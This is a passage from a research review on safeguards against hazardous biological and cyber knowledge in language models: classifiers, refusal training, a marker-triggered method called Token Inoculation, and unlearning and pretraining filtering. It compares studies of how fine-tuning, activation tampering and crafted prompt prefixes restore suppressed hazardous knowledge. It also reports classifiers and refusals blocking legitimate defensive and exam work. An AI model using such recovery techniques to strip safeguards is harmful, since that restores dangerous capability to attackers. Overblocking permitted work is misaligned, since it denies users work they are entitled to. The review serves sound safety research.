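A call is a single request to the model, and one attempt at a task can involve many calls. Opus 4.8 took over the flagged calls for both Claude models. This probably lowered Fable 5's score, since Opus 4.8 scored 18.7% on the benchmark and Fable 5 scored 33.7%. No classifier fired on these tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards are better or worse at stopping misuse.

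Part of the improvement from Fable 5 to Opus 5 comes from a narrower definition of misuse. Anthropic now lets all users search for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version while defenders usually have the source. Anthropic reports that the new classifiers block much less defensive work and catch nearly as much harmful activity. The change to vulnerability searches may not explain the whole improvement, since Opus 5 also has less restrictive biology safeguards than Fable 5.

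Refusal training seems to inconvenience legitimate users much less than the classifiers do. Without the classifiers or added instructions, Opus 5 declined 0.09% of harmless but sensitive prompts and Fable 5 declined 0.01%. These prompts were single questions rather than long technical tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from FrontierBench. A developer can adjust classifiers, and the drop to 5% suggests that the inconvenience caused by the first version was partly the developer's choice.

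### Tying hazardous answers to a marker

Refusal training can be much clumsier than this in a subject where harmful and harmless questions look alike. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) proposes a remedy called Token Inoculation, which trains a model to give hazardous answers when a special marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it isn't. The operator controls the marker and normally leaves it out.

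The first stage continues pretraining on 5,000 of the biology papers that Li and colleagues used as a forget set, together with ordinary Wikipedia text. A program places the marker before each hazardous sentence. To find these sentences, it converts text into lists of numbers that reflect its meaning, known as embeddings, and compares two groups of sentences. One group contains terms from laboratory work that alters organisms, and the other contains terms from clinical medicine. If m_lab and m_clin are the average embeddings of the two groups, the direction from medicine to laboratory work is

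a = (m_lab − m_clin) / ‖m_lab − m_clin‖,

and the hazard score of a sentence with embedding e is the cosine of the angle between e and a. A sentence gets the marker if its score is above 0.15, which is the case for about 40% of them.

The second stage is fine-tuning on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker, each followed by an answer, 500 of the same questions without the marker, each followed by a refusal, and about 7,000 harmless examples. Training never rewards the model for producing the marker. Both stages matter. Without the marks in the first stage, the finished model still answered 36.9% of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

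On the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B, the full method lowered the WMDP biology score from 79.2% to 17.9% and the average on a selection of MMLU subjects from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training on the same refusals lowered the WMDP score to 1.9%, but the MMLU average fell to 47.9% because the model began refusing harmless questions too. Results were weaker on Llama 3.1-8B, where Token Inoculation left the WMDP score at 30.2% and lowered the MMLU average by almost 16 points.

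Lee, Han and Yun rank methods by a score that combines safety S with utility U:

S = 1 − (WMDP after / WMDP before), U = virology after / virology before, score = 2SU / (S + U).

For Qwen2.5-14B, S is 1 − 17.9/79.2 ≈ 0.77. Accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 53.6% to 48.2%, so U is about 0.90 and the combined score is 0.83. RMU, the unlearning baseline, scored 0.69.

This comparison favours refusals because it counts a refusal as a wrong answer and a lucky guess as a right one. If an unlearning method erased all the hazardous knowledge without reducing performance on virology, the model would still get about 25% on WMDP by chance. Its combined score would be only 0.81, which is lower than Token Inoculation's.

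A test with free-form answers avoids most of this problem. The model answered 5.3% of the hazardous questions correctly after Token Inoculation and 8.4% after RMU. Three language models judged whether the responses contained practical detail that could help someone produce a biological hazard, and at least one found such detail in 6.9% of responses after Token Inoculation and 13.8% after RMU. These rates are higher than the rates of correct answers because a wrong answer can still include useful information. Token Inoculation also preserved more virology knowledge. But Lee, Han and Yun retrained their own model to give free-form answers and did not retrain the unlearned models, and they ran each method only once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

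The next table shows how the marker affects Qwen2.5-14B. These tests used a chat format, so the figures differ a little from those above. Each cell gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with the percentage refused in brackets.

| Condition | WMDP biology | MMLU biology | MMLU virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 (0) | 89.6 (0) | 53.6 (0) |
| Marker absent | 10.1 (86.3) | 66.4 (20.4) | 45.2 (25.3) |
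| Operator supplies marker | 80.4 (0) | 84.9 (0) | 53.6 (0) |
| User types marker | 8.2 (88.8) | 57.9 (32.1) | 37.3 (38.0) |

Training tied the hazardous answers to a marker at the start of the model's own reply. Only the operator can put the marker there, so a user can't unlock the model by typing it. When the operator adds it, the hazardous knowledge returns in full. The method considerably limits ordinary users, though, because without the marker the model refuses a fifth of MMLU's biology questions, which are exam questions with no particular connection to weapons.

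Lee, Han and Yun also tested the idea that a model must know a hazard to refuse it precisely. They varied the share of correct answers among the marked training examples from 30% to 100%, and measured

selectivity = 1 − (share of virology questions refused / share of WMDP questions refused).

Selectivity is 0 if the model refuses hazardous and non-hazardous questions equally often, and 1 if it refuses only the hazardous ones. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This is some experimental evidence for the argument that ignorance creates blind spots. But the less knowledgeable models had been trained on false answers, which may harm a model in ways that never learning the subject would not, so the experiment does not show whether a model pretrained on filtered data would refuse less precisely.

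### When someone else has the weights

The main objection is that all these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers or identity checks, which leaves only the refusals. The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that people can remove refusals from open-weight models while leaving ordinary ability intact.

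Token Inoculation doesn't solve this problem. Lee, Han and Yun say the model retains the knowledge, and they designed the method for companies that keep their weights private. Someone with the weights could supply the marker. They say an open-weight release would need additional defences that act on the weights themselves.

Supporters can reply that many of the most capable models are closed, and that the developer of a closed model doesn't need to protect against users who retrain it on their own hardware. Such a developer clearly benefits from keeping the knowledge in the model, and can improve the safeguards after release. This is a good reply as long as the weights stay private. But Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, though it doesn't believe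 such states are currently making this a priority. A state that stole the weights would get the dangerous knowledge with them. If the model had never learned that material, the state would still have to teach it.

Both the method and the objection to it rely on the fact that a model's willingness to help is easy to separate from its ability. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding one marker cut refusals of hazardous questions from 86% to zero and raised accuracy from 10% to 80%, with no change to the weights. Developers can therefore add refusals without sacrificing much ability, but attackers who have the weights can remove them just as easily.

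Refusals don't entirely avoid the problem of separating dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge. The developer still has to decide which requests to refuse, and the refused biology questions and flagged engineering tasks show how hard that is even when the model keeps everything it knows. But mistakes in that decision are easier to correct in a classifier than in the weights.

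## Whether unlearned knowledge is still in the weights

Unlearning should protect a model better than refusals when someone else has the weights, but only if the knowledge is no longer in them. Further training usually brings an unlearned ability back, and researchers disagree about whether the training recovers facts that were still in the weights or teaches them again. This matters for safety because, if the facts must be taught again, someone needs a set of virology papers to get virology answers out of the model, and so gains much less from it.

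### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger's 2024 test distinguishes recovering forgotten facts from teaching them again. It retrains a model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on the others. For example, the date of a treaty doesn't reveal when an unrelated bridge opened, so if retraining on the treaty's date helps the model answer correctly about the bridge, the bridge's date must still have been in the weights.

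Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B. They tested it with questions about the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU subjects sorted into categories with little in common, and their own filtered version of WMDP. Each run retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They compared RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, at settings that lowered the model's accuracy on retained subjects by no more than 5%.

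Every treated model had a recovery rate of at least 88%, meaning that after retraining it scored at least 88% as high as the original model did after the same retraining. Retraining both models gave them the same practice at multiple-choice questions, so that practice doesn't explain the recovery. The rate includes correct guesses, but if the original scored 65%, a treated model with an 88% recovery rate would still reach about four-fifths of the original's margin over chance. Most of the knowledge had therefore stayed in the weights.

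Two further experiments support this reading. In one, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays and applied the retraining to a model that had never seen any of them. Its accuracy on the birthdays left out of the retraining reached at most 31.2%, so retraining on some of the facts hardly helps a model that doesn't know the others. In the other, they built a model whose weights were certain to still contain the unlearned knowledge. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

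Stronger unlearning didn't remove the facts. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the unlearned dates. The need to preserve other abilities therefore doesn't explain why these methods fail to remove the facts.

The exception was recently learned knowledge. When Deeb and Roger taught the original model the random birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35%. Guessing would produce a rate of at least 25%, so these methods came close to removing the birthdays. RMU's recovery rate was still high. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that a developer may be able to erase hazardous material that a customer has just added by fine-tuning. It also suggests that benchmarks such as TOFU, which insert invented facts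 by fine-tuning and then remove them, make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

If a model retrained on some of the unlearned facts scores high on the others, this is strong evidence that the others remained in the weights. A low score is weaker evidence that they are gone, because the unlearning method might have hidden each fact in a different part of the model, where retraining on other facts would not recover it.

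### Relearning from text that doesn't contain the answers

An attacker is unlikely to have a list of independent facts, so other researchers have tried retraining on easily available text. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, took 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same topics, and had a GPT model use them to write paragraphs of general background, making sure that none directly answered a test question. After retraining on this text, models answered 70 hazardous questions without multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

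In one set of runs, negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowered Zephyr-7B's average grade from 5.92 to 1, and retraining on the background text raised it to 5.08. Results for gradient ascent and gradient difference were similar. Part of the increase may be restored fluency, since unlearning had left some models writing broken sentences that would get a low grade whatever the models knew. RMU did better on sentence completion. Hu and colleagues could restore the model's multiple-choice answers by retraining it, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences correctly again.

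*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared unlearning with refusal training, starting from Zephyr-7B, which answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The table shows the model's accuracy, in per cent, after each treatment and after two attempts to recover the knowledge.

| Stage | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
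| After treatment | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| After altering activations, weights unchanged | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training. Ten examples restored 92% of the accuracy RMU removed, compared with 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three models regained their full accuracy.

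Łucki and colleagues call the examples unrelated because they contain none of the hazardous knowledge, but they came from WMDP's retain set, which covers neighbouring subjects such as general biology. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) suggests that the subject matters. In models whose internal representations had been steered away from the hazard, much as RMU does, a few samples from the forget set or a related subject fully restored the knowledge, while samples from unrelated subjects did not. The 2024 claim therefore seems to hold for text from a neighbouring field, but not for text on any subject.

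In the same work, attacks aimed at biology could also restore knowledge of cybersecurity. This is hard to explain as reteaching, because biology text can't teach a model to find software flaws. A single general disturbance that suppressed knowledge of both subjects would explain it.

### Sentence structure and topic

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, February 2026) argued that the sentence structure of the retraining text matters more than its topic. Earlier work using a benchmark called BLUR had concluded that retraining works best on text about the forgotten topic. But the benchmark's sets of retraining text differed in size, so models received more updates on some sets than on others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score during retraining, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. For facts about Harry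 Potter, even placeholder Latin worked about as well as text about the characters.

Their main experiment used the invented authors in TOFU. A model forgot ten authors, and the test asked for the full names of those authors. One retraining set contained other questions about the same people, such as where they were born. Another set asked for full names, in nearly the same words as the test, but about different authors whom the model had been allowed to remember. To measure how alike two sentences are, Yoon and colleagues used

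similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence),

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other. For example, "born in Rome" and "born in Lima" differ in 3 of 12 characters, so their similarity is 0.75. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

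After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on similarly worded questions about other people restored the forgotten names, while retraining on the same authors recovered none of them. This is evidence that the names were suppressed rather than erased, because one invented author's biography can't reveal another's name. The model seems to have learned not to answer a certain kind of question, and retraining on such questions seems to have reversed this.

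Yoon and colleagues propose paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning. In their experiments, this reduced relearning, sped up forgetting and did less damage to the rest of the model. However, most of the evidence comes from facts inserted by fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found easier to remove. The methods tested here also work by lowering the probability of particular sentences. Topic may matter more for methods like RMU, which disrupt the model's processing whenever a subject comes up.

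### Why so little training is enough

These results have a fairly simple mechanical explanation. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input a by a table of weights W, and that this step helps produce a fact. Unlearning changes the weights by a small amount ΔW, so the output becomes

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa.

Unlearning changes a weight matrix W to W + ΔW, so for an input a the layer now outputs Wa + ΔWa. The original result Wa is still part of the sum, but ΔWa changes the activations so that later layers can't use them. Further training only has to cancel this disturbance, not rebuild W, which took a whole pretraining run. To remove the fact, ΔW would have to cancel the particular part of W that produces it, and methods that lower an output probability or scramble activations can achieve their objective without finding that part.

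Łucki and colleagues provide the most direct support for this account. They restored the RMU model's full accuracy by altering its activations while it ran, without changing any weights, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. They also found that RMU's effect depended heavily on about 0.9% of the weights. Setting these to zero raised accuracy on hazardous biology from 29.9% to 54.0%, even though deleting weights can't add facts to a model.

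An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how an association can survive unlearning. They trained a model to memorise lists of common names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" often appeared together, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. When they retrained it on passages that stopped at "Anthony", without "Mark" ever following, the model still became more likely to produce "Mark" next. If the pair had appeared seven times in a memorised passage, it returned in every test after 17 steps of retraining, but if it had appeared only once, it never returned. Unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them. Facts that pretraining repeats often may therefore be the easiest to bring back.

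Newer measurements suggest that attackers and defenders tend to change the same part of the model. When Sondej and colleagues simulated an attacker with 50 steps of fine-tuning, 34% of the analysed weight changes were in the 50 strongest directions of activity on hazardous text, about the same share as with older unlearning methods. So ordinary fine-tuning is likely to overwrite the changes those methods made, even if the attacker knows nothing about how the unlearning worked.

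Looking inside a model can confirm that knowledge remains, but can't easily show that the knowledge is gone. In a small controlled experiment, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model to stop it producing a memorised secret. A classifier trained on the model's activations still detected the secret's trace perfectly, and the secret came back after one to three steps of training. That training used the secret itself, so the secret's quick return is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than the classifier's result. Knowledge can also remain when it can't be read from the activations. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers from the activations at each layer of a model unlearned with RMU, they got at most 31.8% right. The knowledge was still recoverable, so RMU had cleared it from the activations but left it in the weights.

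### Methods hardened against further training

Defenders of unlearning can answer that most of these methods were not designed to withstand retraining. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) included some that were. It applied eight methods to Llama 3 8B and tested 65 versions of the model, using five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with activations or weights. RepNoise adds noise to harmful representations to make fine-tuning harder, and TAR trains the model against simulated attacks. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) is also an unlearning method. For some of the methods, the table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP biology and a conversation score out of 10.

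| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and recovered more than 30 points of accuracy for every method that had kept the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. TAR resisted the attacks much better, but its model could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance is weak evidence about whether a useful model can have the same protection.

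Che and colleagues drew some of their fine-tuning text from the forget set, so part of the recovery may have been reteaching. Reteaching probably doesn't explain most of it, because one step on 64 passages is very little training for a gain of 25 points. RepNoise also failed in Deeb and Roger's test, which is designed to exclude reteaching. They had to search through more training settings than usual, but the treated model eventually performed as well after fine-tuning as the original model did. A model may therefore appear to resist an attack only because the tester chose the wrong learning rate.

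The 2024 experiments used small, older models, but their main finding has held up for the older methods. In September 2026, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* retrained 11 unlearned versions of the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, models treated with RMU regained 27 points, and those treated with a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. Some versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had hardly changed them or had already ruined their general ability. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which surveys work up to mid-2026, concludes that none of the methods it reviewed makes a model equivalent to one trained without the forget set.

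### How well RepSelect holds up

The best recent claim of improvement is for RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues' method for steering an edit away from patterns that hazardous and harmless text share. Their fine-tuning test borrowed Deeb and Roger's idea, using pretrained knowledge instead of invented facts. They made the model unlearn paraphrases of 189 hazardous biology questions, retrained it on about half of them for ten passes, and tested it on the other half. On Llama 3.1 8B, tokens in the correct answers had an average probability of 1.7% after unlearning and at most 3.3% during retraining.

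Sondej and colleagues also tried an attack that uses knowledge of how RepSelect works, concentrating its changes where RepSelect makes its own. It did no better, raising the probability only to 2.3%. Prompting with five examples from the same subject also failed to recover the knowledge from the RepSelect model, which scored 0.1% on hazardous biology, compared with 51.1% for the NPO model and 51.7% for the untreated model.

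In the main comparison, the older methods removed little biology knowledge under the shared limit on disruption, so RepSelect's lead over them reflects both better forgetting and better resistance to relearning. The results on text about animal abuse separate the two more clearly. Several older methods matched RepSelect before the fine-tuning attack, which then completely reversed their unlearning.

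RepSelect's results on animal abuse were modest. For Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning raised the average token probability from 12.8% to 17.8%. Sondej and colleagues point out that small reductions multiply over a long answer. If each token is 13% less likely, a 50-token answer keeps about 0.1% of its original probability (0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001). But this calculation applies to one exact wording, and a model can usually say the same harmful thing in many ways.

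It is also unclear whether RepSelect removes the biology facts or only hides them better. Deeb and Roger's test works when one mechanism hides many facts, so that retraining on some exposes the rest. RepSelect avoids the broad patterns that facts share and edits narrower ones. If it hides facts mostly one by one, retraining on half of them might leave the other half hidden. Measuring the probability of an answer's exact wording doesn't resolve this either, because a model could give every answer a low probability and still rank the correct one first. A stronger test would have the model choose between options after retraining, and compare it with a model that never learned the facts.

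Another candidate is FRP, a method in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026). On TOFU, retraining on a mixture of forgotten and retained facts recovered less of the forgotten knowledge after FRP than after any other unlearning method tested. FRP's lead was less consistent when the retraining used only forgotten or only retained facts. This result is weaker than RepSelect's on pretrained knowledge. It shows slower relearning, since the mixture included the forgotten facts themselves, and the setting was easy, since TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning.

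### Models whose weights stay private

Developers who host their models can reply that users never get the weights, and the results of Che and colleagues partly support this defense. Their best prompt attacks raised accuracy on hazardous questions by only 1 or 2 points for several methods and 8 for RMU, though by 14 for ELM. If no prompt can retrieve the hidden knowledge, a hosted model may be safe enough.

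The reply doesn't cover developers who let customers fine-tune through an API. Hu and colleagues count such customers as possible attackers, and a developer might find it hard to recognise an attack that uses background paragraphs containing no hazardous answers. Li and colleagues suggest running unlearning after the customer's training, which prevents this attack as long as the customer can't train the model again afterwards.

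Tampering tests can also help developers of hosted models anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has found yet. In 64 of Che and colleagues' 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The same was true of 60 models when fine-tuning was compared with a private set of prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute. Fine-tuning results are therefore a cautious estimate of what a good prompt might achieve. They don't show that such a prompt exists, and for most methods fine-tuning recovered much more than prompting did.

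Prompts alone can recover hazardous knowledge from an RMU model. Deeb and Roger cite work that extracted such knowledge with hand-written prompts after many automated attacks had failed. Łucki and colleagues raised RMU's accuracy on hazardous biology from 29.9% to 53.9% by placing certain passages of text before a question. They needed access to the weights to find these passages, and an outsider wouldn't have that access. The same kind of attack raised the NPO model to 46.0% and the refusal-trained model to 49.0%, so unlearning had no consistent advantage over refusal training, even against prompts.

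## Whether ignorance built in during pretraining lasts

A model that never learned virology has no knowledge of it to restore, so further training has to teach it the subject. Advocates of filtering therefore expect filtered models to resist further training much better than models that learned the subject and then had it removed. Most experiments support them, but the size of the advantage varies enormously, and in some experiments filtered models learn the missing material from very little text.

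### Training that doesn't contain the answers

EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on general Wikipedia articles, with the same settings it used for hazardous papers. An unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on hazardous text, soon lost its protection, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. Such articles teach very little advanced virology, so the circuit-broken model must have kept its knowledge, and the filtered models seem to have had little hazardous knowledge to recover.

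Tampering with activations had fully restored Łucki and colleagues' RMU model. On EleutherAI's filtered models, the same attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test but not on the cloze test, where a model never sees the options side by side. EleutherAI suspects that the attack made the models better at picking out plausible options without adding any knowledge of biology. This explanation is plausible because a model can guess the answers to many of the benchmark's questions, but it remains a conjecture.

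Filtering gives much less protection against behaviour that requires no special facts. EleutherAI also attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another research group, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text. It fine-tuned both for 1,218 steps on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. On average, versions of the filtered model resisted the attack only slightly better than versions of the unfiltered one.

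### Teaching the withheld subject

In its main test, EleutherAI fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 biology papers that Li and colleagues had chosen as a forget set. It ran this attack four times per model, twice changing all the weights and twice training a small adapter. Each run made two passes through the papers, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. EleutherAI estimates that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only after pretraining.

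This is still a small amount of training compared with pretraining. The attack added about 0.06% to the 550 billion tokens the models had already trained on. Each attack took about 34 GPU-hours (17 hours on two GPUs), while pretraining one of the models took about 15,600 GPU-hours on a slightly older chip.

Shilov and colleagues instead measured how much training a model needs to catch up. They fine-tuned the 254-million-parameter models from their Wikipedia experiment on equal amounts of biology and other text, until each predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did. Biology had made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the original training set, or about 137 million. The last column of the table compares the amount of biology text used in fine-tuning with that figure.

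| Model | Steps to catch up | Biology tokens | Share of original biology text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

The models trained with filtering or SGTM, the localisation method, needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training set contained. This suggests they were mostly learning the subject from scratch. The RMU model needed less than a tenth, which fits the other evidence that unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in place.

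### Slow relearning in a weak model

A model may also relearn slowly because it is bad at learning anything. EleutherAI notes that TAR, the hardened unlearning method, also struggled to resist fine-tuning. TAR showed partial resistance in Che and colleagues' tests, but the resulting model could barely hold a conversation. The SGTM model had a milder version of this problem, since its general knowledge was slightly worse than that of the filtered models.

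To test whether the SGTM model resisted retraining because its general knowledge was weaker, Shilov and colleagues compared it with copies of the filtered models saved earlier in training, when their general knowledge was about as poor as the finished SGTM model's. They gave these copies the same fine-tuning. The SGTM model took about as many steps to catch up as the weakly filtered copy. For roughly the first 100 steps, it also remained worse at biology than the strictly filtered copy. Weaker general knowledge therefore doesn't explain why SGTM resists retraining as well as filtering does.

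In this experiment, both filtered models finished with better general knowledge than the unfiltered one but still took more than 300 steps to catch up on biology, so filtering doesn't need the same defence.

The comparison also showed a flaw in SGTM. Its biology loss at first fell faster than that of the weakly filtered copy, and the two followed the same path only later. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM may have removed some of the biology only superficially, although much of it took a long time to return.

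### Why the advantage varies so much

In the Wikipedia experiment, restoring the filtered models took about seven times as much biology text as restoring the RMU model. Rathi and Radford found a much smaller difference for document filtering. They fine-tuned their medical models on PubMed papers until each model's loss on such papers matched the unfiltered model's, using whichever learning rate took the fewest steps. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model took 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model. A model trained with loss masking took 3 times as many, and one trained with token removal 13 times.

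The thoroughness of the filter matters, since token removal did much better than document filtering. The choice of text may matter too. Rathi and Radford pretrained their models on educational web pages, so fine-tuning on PubMed taught them the style of research papers as well as medicine. A filtered model could therefore match the unfiltered model's loss partly by learning that style. Shilov and colleagues used the same kind of text for pretraining and fine-tuning, so this effect could contribute less to their results.

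A newer study found a much lower figure on the same measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents most related to medicine from FineWeb-Edu, up to 20% of its tokens, and pretrained a model with about 1 billion parameters on the rest. The model matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. It seems unlikely that a model could learn the missing medical knowledge from so little text, so much of the improvement probably came from adapting to the style of the papers.

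Deeb and Roger avoided a similar problem with unlearned models by giving the original model the same retraining before comparing scores. If the unfiltered medical model were also trained on PubMed, its loss would fall too, and the filtered model would have to learn more medicine to match it. Until someone makes that comparison, the token counts are more useful for ranking safeguards within one experiment than for estimating how much training an attacker would need.

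### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi also tried to make relearning harder by using some of the discarded documents as negative examples. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent to raise the model's loss on medical text. Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but it did little general damage here, perhaps because ordinary pretraining continued between the ascent steps.

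The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. RMU and suppression were both added to document filtering, so the RMU figures aren't comparable with those for RMU alone.

| Parameters | Document filtering | With RMU added | Token filtering | With suppression added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
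| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression raised the amount of text needed about twentyfold, while general loss was only 0.03 higher than with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression and more aggressive token filtering for that size than for the others, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The model also lost somewhat more biology knowledge than the one that had only document filtering.

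Suppression's advantage shrank when the attack continued. Glarou and Jaggi extended the fine-tuning of their two largest models to 0.08% of the pretraining amount, far beyond the point where the models had matched the unfiltered model's loss. On medical questions, the suppressed models then did about as well as the token-filtered ones, but still worse than the document-filtered ones. Suppression seems to slow relearning most at the start, and an attacker who expects this can keep training.

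### Why larger models are cheaper to restore

Whether these safeguards scale well depends on how one measures the cost. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw roughly nine times as much text as the smallest. The text needed to restore the document-filtered model nevertheless fell slightly. As a share of pretraining, it went from

0.13 million / 2.26 billion ≈ 0.006%

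at the smallest size to

0.10 million / 20.6 billion ≈ 0.0005%

at the largest. With suppression, the number of tokens rose more than fivefold, but their share of pretraining still fell from about 0.017% to 0.010%.

Rathi and Radford found the same trend in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Undoing any of the safeguards they tested took proportionally less retraining in larger models. This proportion fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's lead over unlearning widened with model size, even though filtering also became relatively easier to undo.

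This is compatible with the finding that compute slowdown grows with model size, because a larger filtered model can be further behind an unfiltered model of its own size and still learn the missing material faster. Compute slowdown measures the filtered model's deficit in medicine by comparing it with a much smaller training run that starts from random weights. An attacker starts with a model that already has English, general biology and some ability to reason. A larger model has more of all three and probably learns more from each page.

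A large slowdown doesn't necessarily make an attack expensive. Developers would need to measure the cost of fine-tuning directly, preferably at several model sizes, because a result from a small model is likely to overstate a large one's relative protection.

### Whether ignorance itself slows relearning

Even perfect removal of a fact doesn't guarantee that a model will be slow to learn it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, defining perfect removal as zero mutual information between the model and the answer.

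A model with a single weight θ is enough to show the idea. Let the model's output be θ, and let the correct answer y be either −1 or 1. If θ is 0, the model reveals nothing about y. Now fine-tune it on the answer with the loss

L = ½(θ − y)².

The gradient is θ − y, so one step of size 1 changes the weight to

0 − (0 − y) = y.

The model has gone from complete ignorance to the right answer in one step, but the training data had to supply y. Removal ensures that the model needs an outside source for the information, but does not ensure that the model will learn it slowly.

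The speed of relearning depends partly on the model's particular weights. Two sets of weights can give identical outputs, much as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both give 12, and yet respond differently to further training. Rosati and colleagues tested this on EleutherAI's unfiltered and strong-filter models. They changed each model's weights without changing its outputs, which takes little compute and no data or training, and then fine-tuned the models on WMDP biology for 293 updates. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, in per cent.

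| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Strong filter, original form | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Strong filter, faster form | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, slower form | 61.5 | 42.7 |

The faster form of the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered model did. The slower form of the unfiltered model, which had seen all the hazardous text in pretraining, did slightly worse on held-out questions than the original filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance EleutherAI reported is an artefact of how the weights represent the models, and that filtering may provide little or no resistance.

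The evidence doesn't go quite that far. On held-out questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the faster form reduced the filtered model's deficit from about 15 points to 6 but didn't remove it. With three runs and a spread of up to 5 points on those two scores, the remaining gap could be real or noise. Only the filtered model had a faster form, and the unfiltered model might have gained from one too. The attack was also very short, at 293 updates compared with EleutherAI's 10,000 steps. The mathematical argument applies most directly to plain gradient descent, and other training methods need their own analysis.

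Still, the experiment weakens the case that slow relearning proves ignorance, because the unfiltered model had learned the material and could be made to look resistant without losing any of it. A convincing test of a filtered model would have to try several equivalent forms of the model and report the fastest recovery.

### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model, because the model can use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the relevant abstract but easy with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness.

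This was a test of reading comprehension, since each abstract contained the answer. The result shows that the filtered model keeps the general ability to use biological text, which developers want to preserve for legitimate science. It doesn't show that the model could combine several papers into a workable plan, which is much harder.

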